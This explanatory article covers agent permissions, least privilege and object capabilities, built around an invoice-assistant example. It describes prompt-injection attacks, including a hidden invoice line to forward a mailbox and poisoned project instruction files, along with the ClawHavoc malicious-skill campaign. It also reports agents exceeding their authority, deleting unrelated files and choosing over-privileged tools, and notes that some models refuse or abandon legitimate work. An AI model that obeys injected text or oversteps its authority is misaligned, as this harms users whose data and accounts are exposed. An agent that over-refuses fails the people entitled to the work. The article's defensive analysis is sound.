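# Permissions and trust scores for the tools, skills and sub-agents of AI agents

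## How an agent's components get their power to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. For example, it might search a mailbox, run a script or hand part of the job to a second agent. Its components are the tools, skills and sub-agents that it calls, loads or starts. Many components come from strangers. Users find them in registries, which are public catalogues much like a phone's app store, and often install them with a single command. Whoever runs the agent has to decide what each component may do and needs a way to enforce that decision. This is difficult because a component's power often comes from outside the component.

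### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer puts it inside a host program and gives it a list of tools, which are functions outside the model such as sending mail or reading a file. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lays out the cycle:

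1. The host sends the model the user's request together with the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a structured block that names a tool and gives its arguments, and then stops.
3. The host reads the block, runs the function and captures the output.
4. The host sends the conversation back to the model with the output attached.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model writes an answer instead of a request.

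The model only produces requests to use tools, and the host runs them, so the host is the obvious place to refuse a request. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and any refusal has to happen there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check every action when it is invoked, rather than rely on a broad credential granted when the agent started. The model also never sees a tool's code, and chooses tools by the descriptions their authors wrote.

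A user might ask an assistant each month to total that month's invoices from their mailbox and send the sum to the accountant. The assistant has a mail tool that can search, read and send, and a PDF skill that the user downloaded from a registry. It starts a sub-agent to read the attachments, which keeps its main conversation short. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, and the host runs the search and returns a list of messages. The sub-agent reads the attached PDFs and returns the amounts. The model then adds them up and outputs a request for the host to send one message.

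### Tools, servers, skills and sub-agents

The mail tool could be part of the host program, but connecting every agent to every service by hand is tedious. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that avoids this work. A separate program, the MCP server, offers a set of tools, and the host opens one client connection to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling the user's consent. It also has the host keep the full conversation and give servers only what they need. A server can run on the user's own machine or on the internet.

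The protocol's maintainers warn in its specification that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and acknowledge that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that a server declares the form of its inputs and outputs but not the access it needs. A server that advertises file search might therefore also run shell commands, and nothing in the protocol would detect it.

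In the open Agent Skills format, which Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. When the agent starts, it loads only the names and descriptions of its skills. If a task matches a skill, the agent reads the full instructions into the conversation and follows them, running any scripts they call for.

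A page of written instructions can do damage because the model that reads it has tools, and the host will run whatever the instructions get the model to request. The same page is close to harmless in an agent with no shell and no network access. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance", made for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. The skill's instructions told users to download and run a program from an outside account before doing anything else, and that program was a trojan. No antivirus engine flagged the package. It contained almost no code, so a scanner that looks only for hostile code in the package would find nothing.

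A sub-agent is an agent that another agent, the orchestrator, starts to do part of a task. It runs its own loop. The orchestrator uses it much like a tool, sending a request and getting text back, but Surapani and colleagues note that a sub-agent can bring hidden prompts, a separate memory and its own credentials.

### The chain of parties

With ordinary software, the person who clicks "send" is usually the person who wants the message sent. An agent pulls these roles apart. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers, and the invoice assistant has all of them:

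| Party | In the invoice task |
|---|---|
| User | Wants the total sent, and owns the mailbox |
| Operator | Configures the agent, picks its tools, supplies its credentials |
| Orchestrator | Plans the steps and proposes each call |
| Sub-agent | Reads the attachments and reports amounts |
| Tool | Searches, reads and sends mail |

In a company the operator might be the IT department. On a home computer the operator and the user are normally the same person, which removes one check.

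The credential, here an access token for the mail account, should be held by the host or the server behind the mail tool. The model does not need to see it, though some skills expose it anyway by instructing the agent to paste keys into commands. When the host sends a message, the mail service receives a well-formed request with a valid token. It cannot determine whether the user wanted that message, the orchestrator misread something, or a stranger's instructions prompted it. A program that holds legitimate authority and acts for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy, a problem known in computer security long before language models.

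This is also why permission and authority need separate words. A permission is a rule that lets a component perform a named operation directly. Authority is everything the component can bring about, including what it can cause others to do. The PDF skill may have no permission to send mail, but its output goes to a model that does, so the skill may still be able to cause mail to be sent.

### Ambient authority

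In practice the PDF skill probably has more direct power than that. A program's authority is ambient when it comes merely from who runs the program, which doesn't have to name or present anything for the particular act. Desktop operating systems mostly work this way. When a script tries to open a file, the system lets it if the account it runs under may read that file. A script that came with a PDF skill can therefore read the user's tax returns if the user's account can.

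An agent running under its user's account therefore tends to give whatever it starts all of that account's permissions. Bhardwaj describes OpenClaw's skills as running with the agent's full system privileges. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that local MCP servers may also have direct access to the user's system. The protocol's *Security Policy* adds that when a client launches a server as a local process, both might run with equivalent privilege, and that a malicious server can already execute any code "by virtue of being run".

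If the mail token is in a file that the user can read, a script with this sort of access can read it too, so it does not need to go through the mail tool or persuade the model of anything. This has happened with other credentials. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of OpenClaw's registry by the security firm Koi, describes a supposed weather tool named rankaj. Its code needed no exploit to open the agent's configuration file, which can hold the keys to the user's paid AI services, and post the contents to an outside web address.

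Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes such cases to the lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority, and concludes that installing a skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity. This fairly describes the default, but a user gives away less by confining the agent to a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces. Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, under which a component holds only the permissions its current task needs. A component that totals invoices needs to read a few messages and send one message to one address, but ambient authority gives it access to the whole account.

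### Prompt injection

Now suppose that every component is honest, but one of the invoices contains a hidden instruction, in white type on a white page, to forward every message in the mailbox to an outside address before reporting the total. The PDF skill extracts the hidden line with the rest of the text, and the sub-agent includes it in its report. The orchestrator, which has the mail tool, treats the line as part of its task and sends the host a correctly formed request, with a valid token, to forward the mailbox.

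Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or tool result that a model follows as if its user had written it. It works because the user's request, a skill's instructions and a stranger's invoice all reach the model as text in one conversation, with no reliable way to tell which text has the authority to give instructions. Surapani and colleagues describe it as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They also note that an inbox is hard to protect because the agent needs permission to read it and anyone with the address can leave instructions in it.

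Forbidding the model to take outside instructions would make the agent useless, because tool descriptions and skills are themselves outside instructions. Outside content can also change a task in helpful ways. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that a user asks to summarise an issue on a software project's tracker. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Nobody told it to summarise the second issue, but the user is probably pleased. The researchers distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

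The nearest parallel they find in older software is a program that loads new code while running. Web browsers do this on almost every page, and limit the risk by recording which site a script came from and restricting what it can reach. Agents have no good equivalent of either measure. Once an instruction is in the conversation, it is hard to establish where it came from, and attempts to make the model rank its instructions work only some of the time.

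*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security firm Snyk, found that 17.7% of the skills scanned on OpenClaw's registry fetch or process content from untrusted third parties. Many of these skills are benign by design, but an attacker can poison the content they read without altering the skills themselves.

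### ClawHavoc

The invoice job's other way to go wrong is a hostile PDF skill. A well-documented case of hostile skills comes from ClawHub, the registry where OpenClaw's users get most of their skills. In early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security response team Antiy CERT. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. It had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of which seemed to come from a single operation.

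The trick was to give a skill a professional-looking page with a section headed "Prerequisites", which claimed that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users got a link to a password-protected ZIP archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and server login keys. Because the user often ran the command personally, a model immune to prompt injection would not have helped much. More subtly, two of the six skills outside the main operation offered a working search of a betting market, but a line buried in the code gave the attacker a live connection to the machine whenever someone used the search.

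Several groups counted the malicious skills, and their totals measure different things:

| Counter | Malicious | Out of | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | All skills then on ClawHub |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | Updated total as ClawHub grew |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | no total given | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository |
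| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 5 February | 76 | 3,984 | Only skills that a person had confirmed |

Adding these counts together would be misleading. The figure of 76 is a minimum, because the Snyk team ran out of time to check everything its scanner had flagged. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, but those skills were not necessarily malicious. Antiy CERT's figure includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down, and may count some skills more than once. The counts differ even for a single account, hightower6eu. VirusTotal had tied 314 malicious skills to it by 2 February, and Antiy CERT listed 677 packages three days later. Still, it is clear that hundreds of malicious skills were on offer within days, and that a few accounts uploaded most of them. Koi's February update lists PDF tools among the new disguises.

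ClawHub removed most of what the researchers reported and began to screen its skills. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked between February and May. The proportion looks lower across many marketplaces. The security firm ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, as reported in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). That is about one in 300, compared with Koi's figure of one in eight for ClawHub at its worst. The problem extends beyond OpenClaw. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes a campaign of counterfeit skills for Anthropic's coding agent that had been running since July.

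### Permission, enforcement and belief

Someone deciding whether to let the PDF skill work with the mailbox faces three questions that are easy to confuse: what the skill may do, what enforces that limit, and how far to trust the skill. For this job, it may read the attachments that the sub-agent hands it and return their text. A sentence in the agent's instructions enforces that limit only while the model follows it, and can't stop a script that runs without calling the model. A sandbox without network access keeps the script off the network whatever its code does. Even in a perfect sandbox, the skill can misread a 7 as a 1 or deliberately alter an amount, and the accountant will receive the wrong sum.

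Bhardwaj proposes using a trust score to decide whether to believe a skill. The score is a single number that combines the skill's origin, behaviour, community standing and history. A good score might be a reason to accept the total that the skill returns, but it is much less clearly a reason to let the skill send mail.

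## Least privilege when the task is stated in words

Most thinking about how much a program should be able to do goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Its principle of least privilege states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In 1975 the job was usually done by a program that had already been written, whereas the invoice assistant is given its job in a sentence and a model works out the steps as it goes along.

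### Permission and authority

Least privilege limits what a program may do. Complete mediation, a principle from the same paper, requires the system to check every access to every object. A system can follow one principle and break the other. A host that checks each call against a list allowing everything satisfies complete mediation but not least privilege. A host that issues a narrow mail token but lets scripts open files unchecked applies least privilege to mail but violates complete mediation.

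Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted programs to have no access by default and to get only what someone has explicitly allowed. Ambient authority reverses this default, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes the reversal as routine in coding agents.

Checks of this kind cover permissions, but the user worries about authority, which is everything an agent can bring about, including through other agents. The two can differ widely. Suppose the sub-agent may read mail but not send it, while the orchestrator may send mail but not read it. Each list of permissions looks modest. But the sub-agent reports to the orchestrator in text, so a hidden instruction in an invoice could lead the sub-agent to put private messages in its report and the orchestrator to send them out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread over several agents in a company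 may combine, and proposes looking for risky combinations at design time.

Short permission lists are still useful. If no component is allowed to delete mail and the host checks every call, a hidden instruction can't get mail deleted, even if it persuades the agent to try.

### Five levels

A system can apply least privilege to an agent at five levels. For the invoice task they might look like this:

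| Level | What the system limits | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can see | Mail search, read and send, plus the PDF skill; no shell, no delete |
| Call | Whether this call may run now | Sending only once the total is ready, and only once |
| Arguments | Which values the call may contain | This month's invoices; the accountant's address |
| Returned data | How much of a result comes back | The attachments, without the rest of the thread |
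| What is passed on | What another component receives | The sub-agent gets the attachments and no mail tool |

Choosing which tools a model can see does not control how it uses them, though developers easily confuse the two. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three popular kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools a model gets, but by default none checks each call and its arguments before running it.

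The arguments of a tool call matter a great deal, because "may send mail" covers both writing to the accountant and sending the mailbox's contents to a thief. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, makes the same point about payments under OAuth, the standard by which a user lets an app into an account without giving it the password. OAuth typically grants permission to make transfers, even when the user's request only implied a transfer of $100 to Bob. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy covering the whole task can't give two agents different authority, so it is too blunt for delegation.

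### The argument for least privilege

The case for holding agents to this principle has three premises:

1. A task fixes the permissions it needs.
2. Someone can find out which permissions those are, before or during the work.
3. Withholding all the others costs little.

If these assumptions are true, any further permission is a risk with almost no benefit. They are all fairly plausible for an ordinary program. Its code is fixed, so an engineer can list the operations it might request and remove permission for everything else, though developers of mobile apps have often asked for more than their apps use. An engineer has no such list for a model that writes each step after reading the result of the last one.

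### Whether a task fixes its permissions

The assistant can total a month's invoices in many ways. It might search for the word "invoice" or list every message and filter them. It might use the PDF skill or write its own script, which requires a shell. It might copy the format of last month's message, which requires reading sent mail. All of these routes can end with the right sum in the accountant's inbox, but they need different permissions. The task therefore determines, at best, a collection of sufficient permission sets, with one or more for each route.

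Fixing the route in advance helps less than one would expect. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) builds tasks from groups of related operations in the tables Microsoft and Google publish to show which permissions authorise which operations. A grant F allows a set of operations A(F), and is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows a strictly smaller set. "The least privilege for this task" is well defined only if there is a single minimal set.

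For 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, there were two or more minimal sets, none containing another. On Google the figure was 3.2%. One of the Google cases is reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, the company's data warehouse. Two grants will do:

- `bigquery` allows 286 operations across 10 services, including writing to BigQuery.
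- `cloud-platform.read-only` allows 565 operations across 27 services, and is Google's read-only credential.

Someone who fears tampering should choose the read-only grant, and someone who fears leaks might choose the narrower grant, even though it can write. Counting the operations each grant allows would favour the narrower one, which is not obviously right. Microsoft publishes a privilege level from 1 to 4 for almost every permission, but the levels are coarse. Two alternative permissions for one task are both rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

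Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages don't show how often agents encounter this problem in real use. The problem is also mild compared with ambient authority, since either BigQuery grant gives far less access than a user's whole account. But someone still has to decide which risk matters more, and Xu sensibly recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

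The same action can also be fine in one task and excessive in another, even within a single skill. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that analyses code repositories. If the user asks for a report that takes account of the local machine and is sent to a shared endpoint, the skill has reason to collect local context and send the result out. If the user wants a local summary of risky changes, it has no reason to do either. A permission list written once for the whole skill will be wrong for one of these requests. *SkillScope* therefore defines an action as over-privileged relative to a request if the request doesn't authorise it or the task can be completed without it.

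SkillScope applies this definition in four steps:

1. It maps the skill's written instructions and code into one graph of actions.
2. A language model picks out actions that look doubtful, given what the skill is for.
3. The system generates user requests that would lead to each doubtful action, and runs the skill on them with and without that action.
4. Language models judge whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.

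SkillScope scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, in a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. On 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, it flagged 6,590 as over-privileged, nearly one in ten. That count is probably too high. The F1 score corresponds to 95 correct detections among the 100 over-privileged test skills and 6 false alarms among the 100 benign ones. If 6% of the benign marketplace skills also triggered false alarms, these would account for more than half of the 6,590. Six errors are too few to fix the rate precisely, but even a modest rate would inflate the count substantially when most skills are benign.

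The definition improves on the 1975 wording, "necessary to complete the job", by including whether anyone authorised the action. An agent can reach a point where finishing the job requires something it has no right to do. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission for something nobody had authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for related behaviour on harmless requests, where coding agents sometimes delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. No attacker is involved, and the agent is able to do what the user asked.

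The wording of a request often doesn't determine what it authorises. *SudoBench* (2026) uses pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that look identical to a model until it is told who has authorised what. Without that information, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They got both right only by luck, in 5.8%. Everyday wording can also be too vague. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which tests PAuth, had to reword tasks from an existing benchmark because a phrase like "necessary channels" doesn't specify which channels are necessary.

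A written task description rarely determines on its own which permissions an agent should have, but it might when combined with a chosen way of doing the task, the user's actual wishes and a judgment about which risks matter most.

### Finding the permissions a task needs

The search is easiest when the agent has already planned its calls. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) puts a checking program between the agent and services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent submits its planned calls, and the program looks up which OAuth permissions, called scopes, would authorise each one. It then selects the scopes that minimise the sum of cost(v)·x_v, where x_v is 1 if scope v is selected and 0 otherwise, subject to each planned call being covered by at least one selected scope. By default, cost(v) is the number of calls that scope v allows.

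Picking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the set that grants the least access overall, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one chain of scopes that allows them. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have, keeps the real credentials away from the agent, and checks each call against what the user approved.

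The researchers generated synthetic requests over ten real applications and compared MiniScope with language models that received the same plan and table of scopes. Commercial models from 2025 found the optimal set of scopes for 70% to 83% of requests, and open models for 20% to 34%. MiniScope's solver is guaranteed to find the set that is optimal by its own measure, and the system added 1% to 6% to the running time. Using a language model for this calculation seems pointless when ordinary software does it better and faster.

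MiniScope also found excess permissions in products already on the market. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when its functions needed 32. The extra operations included modifying and deleting mail, although the interface advertised read-only access. Zhu and colleagues found six such configurations among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

MiniScope's weakness is that it finds the permissions the agent's plan needs, which match those the task needs only if the plan is a good one. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete, and the user can refuse. The user gets no such request if the assistant follows the hidden line in the invoice and forwards the mailbox, because it can already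 read and send mail and needs no new scope. Zhu and colleagues state that their system doesn't stop misuse within a scope the user has granted.

The search is much harder without a plan. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks with human-reviewed permission labels. A model receives the instruction and the environment and must write a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute. The benchmark then tests whether the task still works under that policy and whether attacks succeed.

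Frontier models often left out permissions the task required while also granting sensitive ones it never used. More reasoning time didn't fix this and mostly made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. It worked better to split the job into two steps, where the model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then checks the list for entries it can't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

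Models are far better at recognising a small grant of permissions than at writing one. When Xu gave six frontier models ready-made lists of sufficient grants, they chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Agents don't seem to apply this skill in real work, since *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that they frequently pick a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. The models in Xu's test only had to choose a grant, whereas an agent in the middle of a task is mainly trying to finish it.

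An agent's needs also change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that starts in one file and later has to edit a second. A fixed list of permissions would leave the second file open for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, opens the file when the work reaches it and closes it when that step ends. The agent can only request access declared beforehand in a contract, so an instruction it encounters during the task can't create new permissions. Someone still has to write a good contract, but predicting the agent's needs is less demanding because the contract can list what the agent might need without granting it all at the start.

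### Removing a permission and running the task again

Another way to find out whether a task needs a permission is to take the permission away. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this for the instruction files that coding agents read when they open a project. An attacker can plant an order in such a file, for example to upload an archive to an outside machine before finishing the requested change. Aletheia works as follows:

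1. A language model translates the file into a list of permissions, each naming an operation and a resource. The upload becomes three: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows everything on the list.
3. For each permission, Aletheia restores the project and runs the task again with only that permission missing. The order to upload stays in the file.
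4. If both results pass the same functional tests, and the removal really reduced access, Aletheia reports the permission as unnecessary for the task and flags the file.

A file with n permissions therefore takes n + 1 runs. On average the process took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents per file. It flagged all 314 attack files and 3 of 85 benign ones.

The perfect detection rate comes from favourable conditions. Every test used the same model and the same task, renaming a function without changing what it did, and almost anything an attacker wants is unnecessary for that task. The method can't catch a component that abuses a permission its task does need. For example, a PDF skill that alters the amounts on invoices would look proper because its task requires reading invoices.

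An agent may still need a permission even if its task passes the test without it. If the test for the invoice assistant checks only that the total is correct, and not that the accountant received the email, permission to send mail will appear unnecessary. Similarly, if the assistant can extract text with either the PDF skill or a script, each looks unnecessary on its own, but removing both may leave it unable to read an invoice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem with joint removal, and claim only to find permissions that are individually unnecessary.

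The result also applies only to the task tested. A test on a month when every invoice arrives as a PDF gives no evidence about a month when one arrives as a photograph. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, one success shows that the task can be done without the permission, but not how often. A failure shows even less, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of turns for reasons unrelated to the permission.

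### What withholding costs

A human employee who lacks a permission usually asks someone and waits, but agents handle this less well. When *SudoBench* labelled the source of each piece of text, so that models could tell a user's instruction from a stranger's, the models refused 91.2% of the unauthorised requests in its tests of injected instructions but completed only 58.0% of the authorised ones. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents in simulated company settings, finds that some models explore far too widely and others give up on legitimate work.

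In both benchmarks the model has to judge for itself what it may do. An outside check would not fail in this way, but it can still make a task harder. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) present a product from their own company, Skilder, in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. An agent must take on a role, such as first-line support, before it can use that role's tools. In a simulated version, the check blocked every forbidden call that reached it. Two of the six models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, often failed at the extra steps needed to find a role, including on ordinary support tasks that needed no protection.

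The harm done by an overly tight policy also depends on what happens after a refusal. In *Beyond OAuth*, a denied call opens a dialog with the user, so a policy that is slightly too tight interrupts the user instead of making the task fail. An agent left to run overnight has nobody to ask, and cutting off a whole resource such as the network can make some tasks impossible.

These costs are easier to justify for permissions whose misuse can't be undone. An assistant that reads one message too many may do little harm, but nobody can take back a message it shouldn't have sent. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) use this difference to decide which tools a model can see. They rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether its effects are reversible, whether outsiders can observe them and whether it transfers anything of value. The model sees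 a medium- or high-risk tool only when the tool lies on a short path to the goal and trusted evidence shows that the user has authorised it.

The system chooses between paths by adding the cost of the steps to the total risk multiplied by a penalty λ, with low risk counting as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4. At the default λ of 2, one high-risk tool adds as much as eight extra steps. The system will therefore take a long detour to avoid a deletion or a payment, but will still allow one if no other path reaches the goal.

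For the invoice assistant, the send tool would stay hidden while the sub-agent reads attachments and appear once the user has confirmed the accountant as recipient. Instructions hidden in an invoice then couldn't make the sub-agent use the send tool, because it wouldn't be available. On the researchers' own benchmark, this approach eliminated all high-risk tool calls caused by injected text, and tasks that needed such tools still finished. The protection failed when injected text could forge the evidence of authorisation, so confirmation has to come from the user or a trusted check, never from the content of a message.

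Hiding the tool doesn't help once the assistant can see it. Iyer and Babu say that their method doesn't stop bad tool arguments or misuse after authorisation. The assistant eventually has to send one message, and an instruction left over from an invoice could still change the address then. Preventing that requires a permission to send only to the accountant.

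## Object capabilities

There are two ways to let an assistant send mail only to the accountant. The mail service can keep a list of the addresses the assistant may write to, or the host can give the assistant an object that can only send mail to that address. Such an object is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use.

*Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability systems, dates the term "capability" to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for a computer that would run many people's programs at once. In the design, a supervisor program keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not write to it. A program refers to an entry by its position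 in the list. The supervisor looks up every number in that computation's own list, so a program can't reach objects outside the list by guessing numbers.

### Access lists and capabilities

Most computers control access by account rather than by capability. Each file has an access control list of the accounts that may use it, and the operating system checks this list when a program tries to open the file by name. Because the check depends only on the account, every program a user runs can use any file that the user can, which is called ambient authority.

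On paper the two methods look like two ways of storing one table:

| | March invoice | Tax return | Mail to the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | read, write | read, write | send |
| Assistant | read | none | send |
| PDF skill | read | none | none |

Each column of the table is an access list, and each row is a list of capabilities. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that this table has misled many people into thinking access lists and capabilities are equivalent. The table shows permissions at one moment, but not how a program names the thing it wants or who may change the entries.

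Under an access list, a program names a file with a path that anyone can write down, and the system separately checks whether the program may use it. A capability both names the file and grants the right to use it. An access list also has to name the programs it admits, which is awkward when programs constantly start and stop, so in practice the lists name user accounts. An orchestrator that starts a new sub-agent for every batch of invoices would have to edit the list on every file each time. With capabilities, the orchestrator only has to give the new sub-agent the references it needs.

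### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known argument for joining name and right comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Norm Hardy worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and the events took place around 1977:

1. The compiler, which translated users' programs, was in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
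2. The staff wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. For this they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
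5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found the licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the licence for statistics and the user's rights for debugging output. When it opened a file, it could not specify which authority to use, so the system accepted either.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes were inadequate. Forbidding the compiler to write debugging output in SYSX would have affected users who had legitimate files there. Making it refuse the name BILL would not have protected other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs turned out to need more than two, and files were not the only things that needed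 protecting. Eventually, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the staff give the compiler a reference to STAT, and the user gives it a reference to the file for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no reference to it, and so can't give the compiler one. The compiler needs no check, because a file name alone no longer opens a file.

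The same fault occurs in agents. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* demonstrates it with a payments tool connected to a mock business. A scripted model output contained a request to replace the account that receives the business's income with an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it by default. The account number came from a stranger, as the name BILL did, and took effect because of the agent's authority. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, points out that an agent connected to several MCP servers has the combined powers of all of them, so text from a mail server can trigger a command on a shell server.

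Even with capabilities, a careless programmer can write a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues compare such a program to a person who tries every key on the ring until the door opens. A program has to keep track of what each reference is for, and the compiler can do this because its code uses one reference for statistics and another for debugging output.

### How references spread

In an object-capability system, every part of a program is an object with some code and some references to other objects. An object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference. Ordinary object-oriented languages already come close to this. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis, gives the standard account of the model. According to the thesis, an object-oriented language mainly has to forbid a few things to fit the model, such as forging references, reaching into another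 object's private state and communicating through shared global variables.

Under these restrictions, the PDF skill can get a reference to an invoice in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions.** It already had the reference when the system started.
- **Parenthood.** It created the invoice object, and a creator always gets the first reference to what it creates.
- **Endowment.** Whoever created the skill already had a reference to the invoice and built it in.
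- **Introduction.** Another object that has references to both the skill and the invoice sends the skill a message containing the second reference.

Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, nothing either group does can create one. An auditor can therefore draw the objects as dots and the references as arrows and, without reading the skill's code, see which objects the skill could ever reach. An access list doesn't allow this check, since a program might come across any file name at any time.

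### The invoice task in code

Suppose the user has already picked out an invoice, and the host holds a reference called `mailbox` that gives full access to the mail account. The host could prepare the task like this:

```
function readOnly(file):
    return object with
        read(): return file.read()

function mailTo(mailbox, address):
    return object with
        send(text): mailbox.send(address, text)

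invoice    = readOnly(mailbox.attachment("invoice-31.pdf"))
accountant = mailTo(mailbox, "accounts@example.com")
```

The orchestrator receives `invoice`, `accountant` and a reference to the PDF skill, but not `mailbox`. It passes `invoice` to the skill, gets the total back, and calls `accountant.send` with it. The function has no argument for an address, so a hidden line in the invoice cannot change the recipient. A host could instead keep the address as an argument and check it against an approved list, which also works if every route to the mail account includes the check.

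Both functions are examples of attenuation, which means passing on a capability with fewer rights than the holder has. Anyone who has a reference can write such a wrapper without asking an administrator to define a new kind of permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)*, a design for controlling agents in companies, adopts this tradition's rule that a holder can derive a weaker capability to pass on but never a stronger one.

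The skill has a reference to `invoice`, a wrapper that holds a reference to the original file. An auditor who looks only at which objects reference which has to assume that the wrapper might pass the file reference to the skill. To rule this out, the auditor must read the wrapper's two lines of code, which only return the file's contents, but doesn't need to read the thousands of lines in the skill. Miller distinguishes bounds on authority that follow from the references alone from tighter bounds that also depend on the behaviour of a few trusted objects.

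The pseudocode also assumes a suitable language. In ordinary Python, the skill could ignore `invoice` and open the user's tax return by its path.

### Taking access back

Once the orchestrator has given a sub-agent a reference, it can't remove that reference from the sub-agent. Several researchers concluded from this that capability systems can't revoke access. Chander, Dean and Mitchell called revocation "infeasible" in such systems in 2001.

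The solution dates from 1974, when David Redell described a forwarding object now called a caretaker. The orchestrator creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. It keeps the switch and gives the sub-agent the forwarder instead of `accountant` itself. The forwarder relays every message to `accountant` as long as the switch is on. When the orchestrator turns the switch off, the sub-agent still has its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder stops relaying messages. If the sub-agent has shared the forwarder with others, they all lose access at the same moment.

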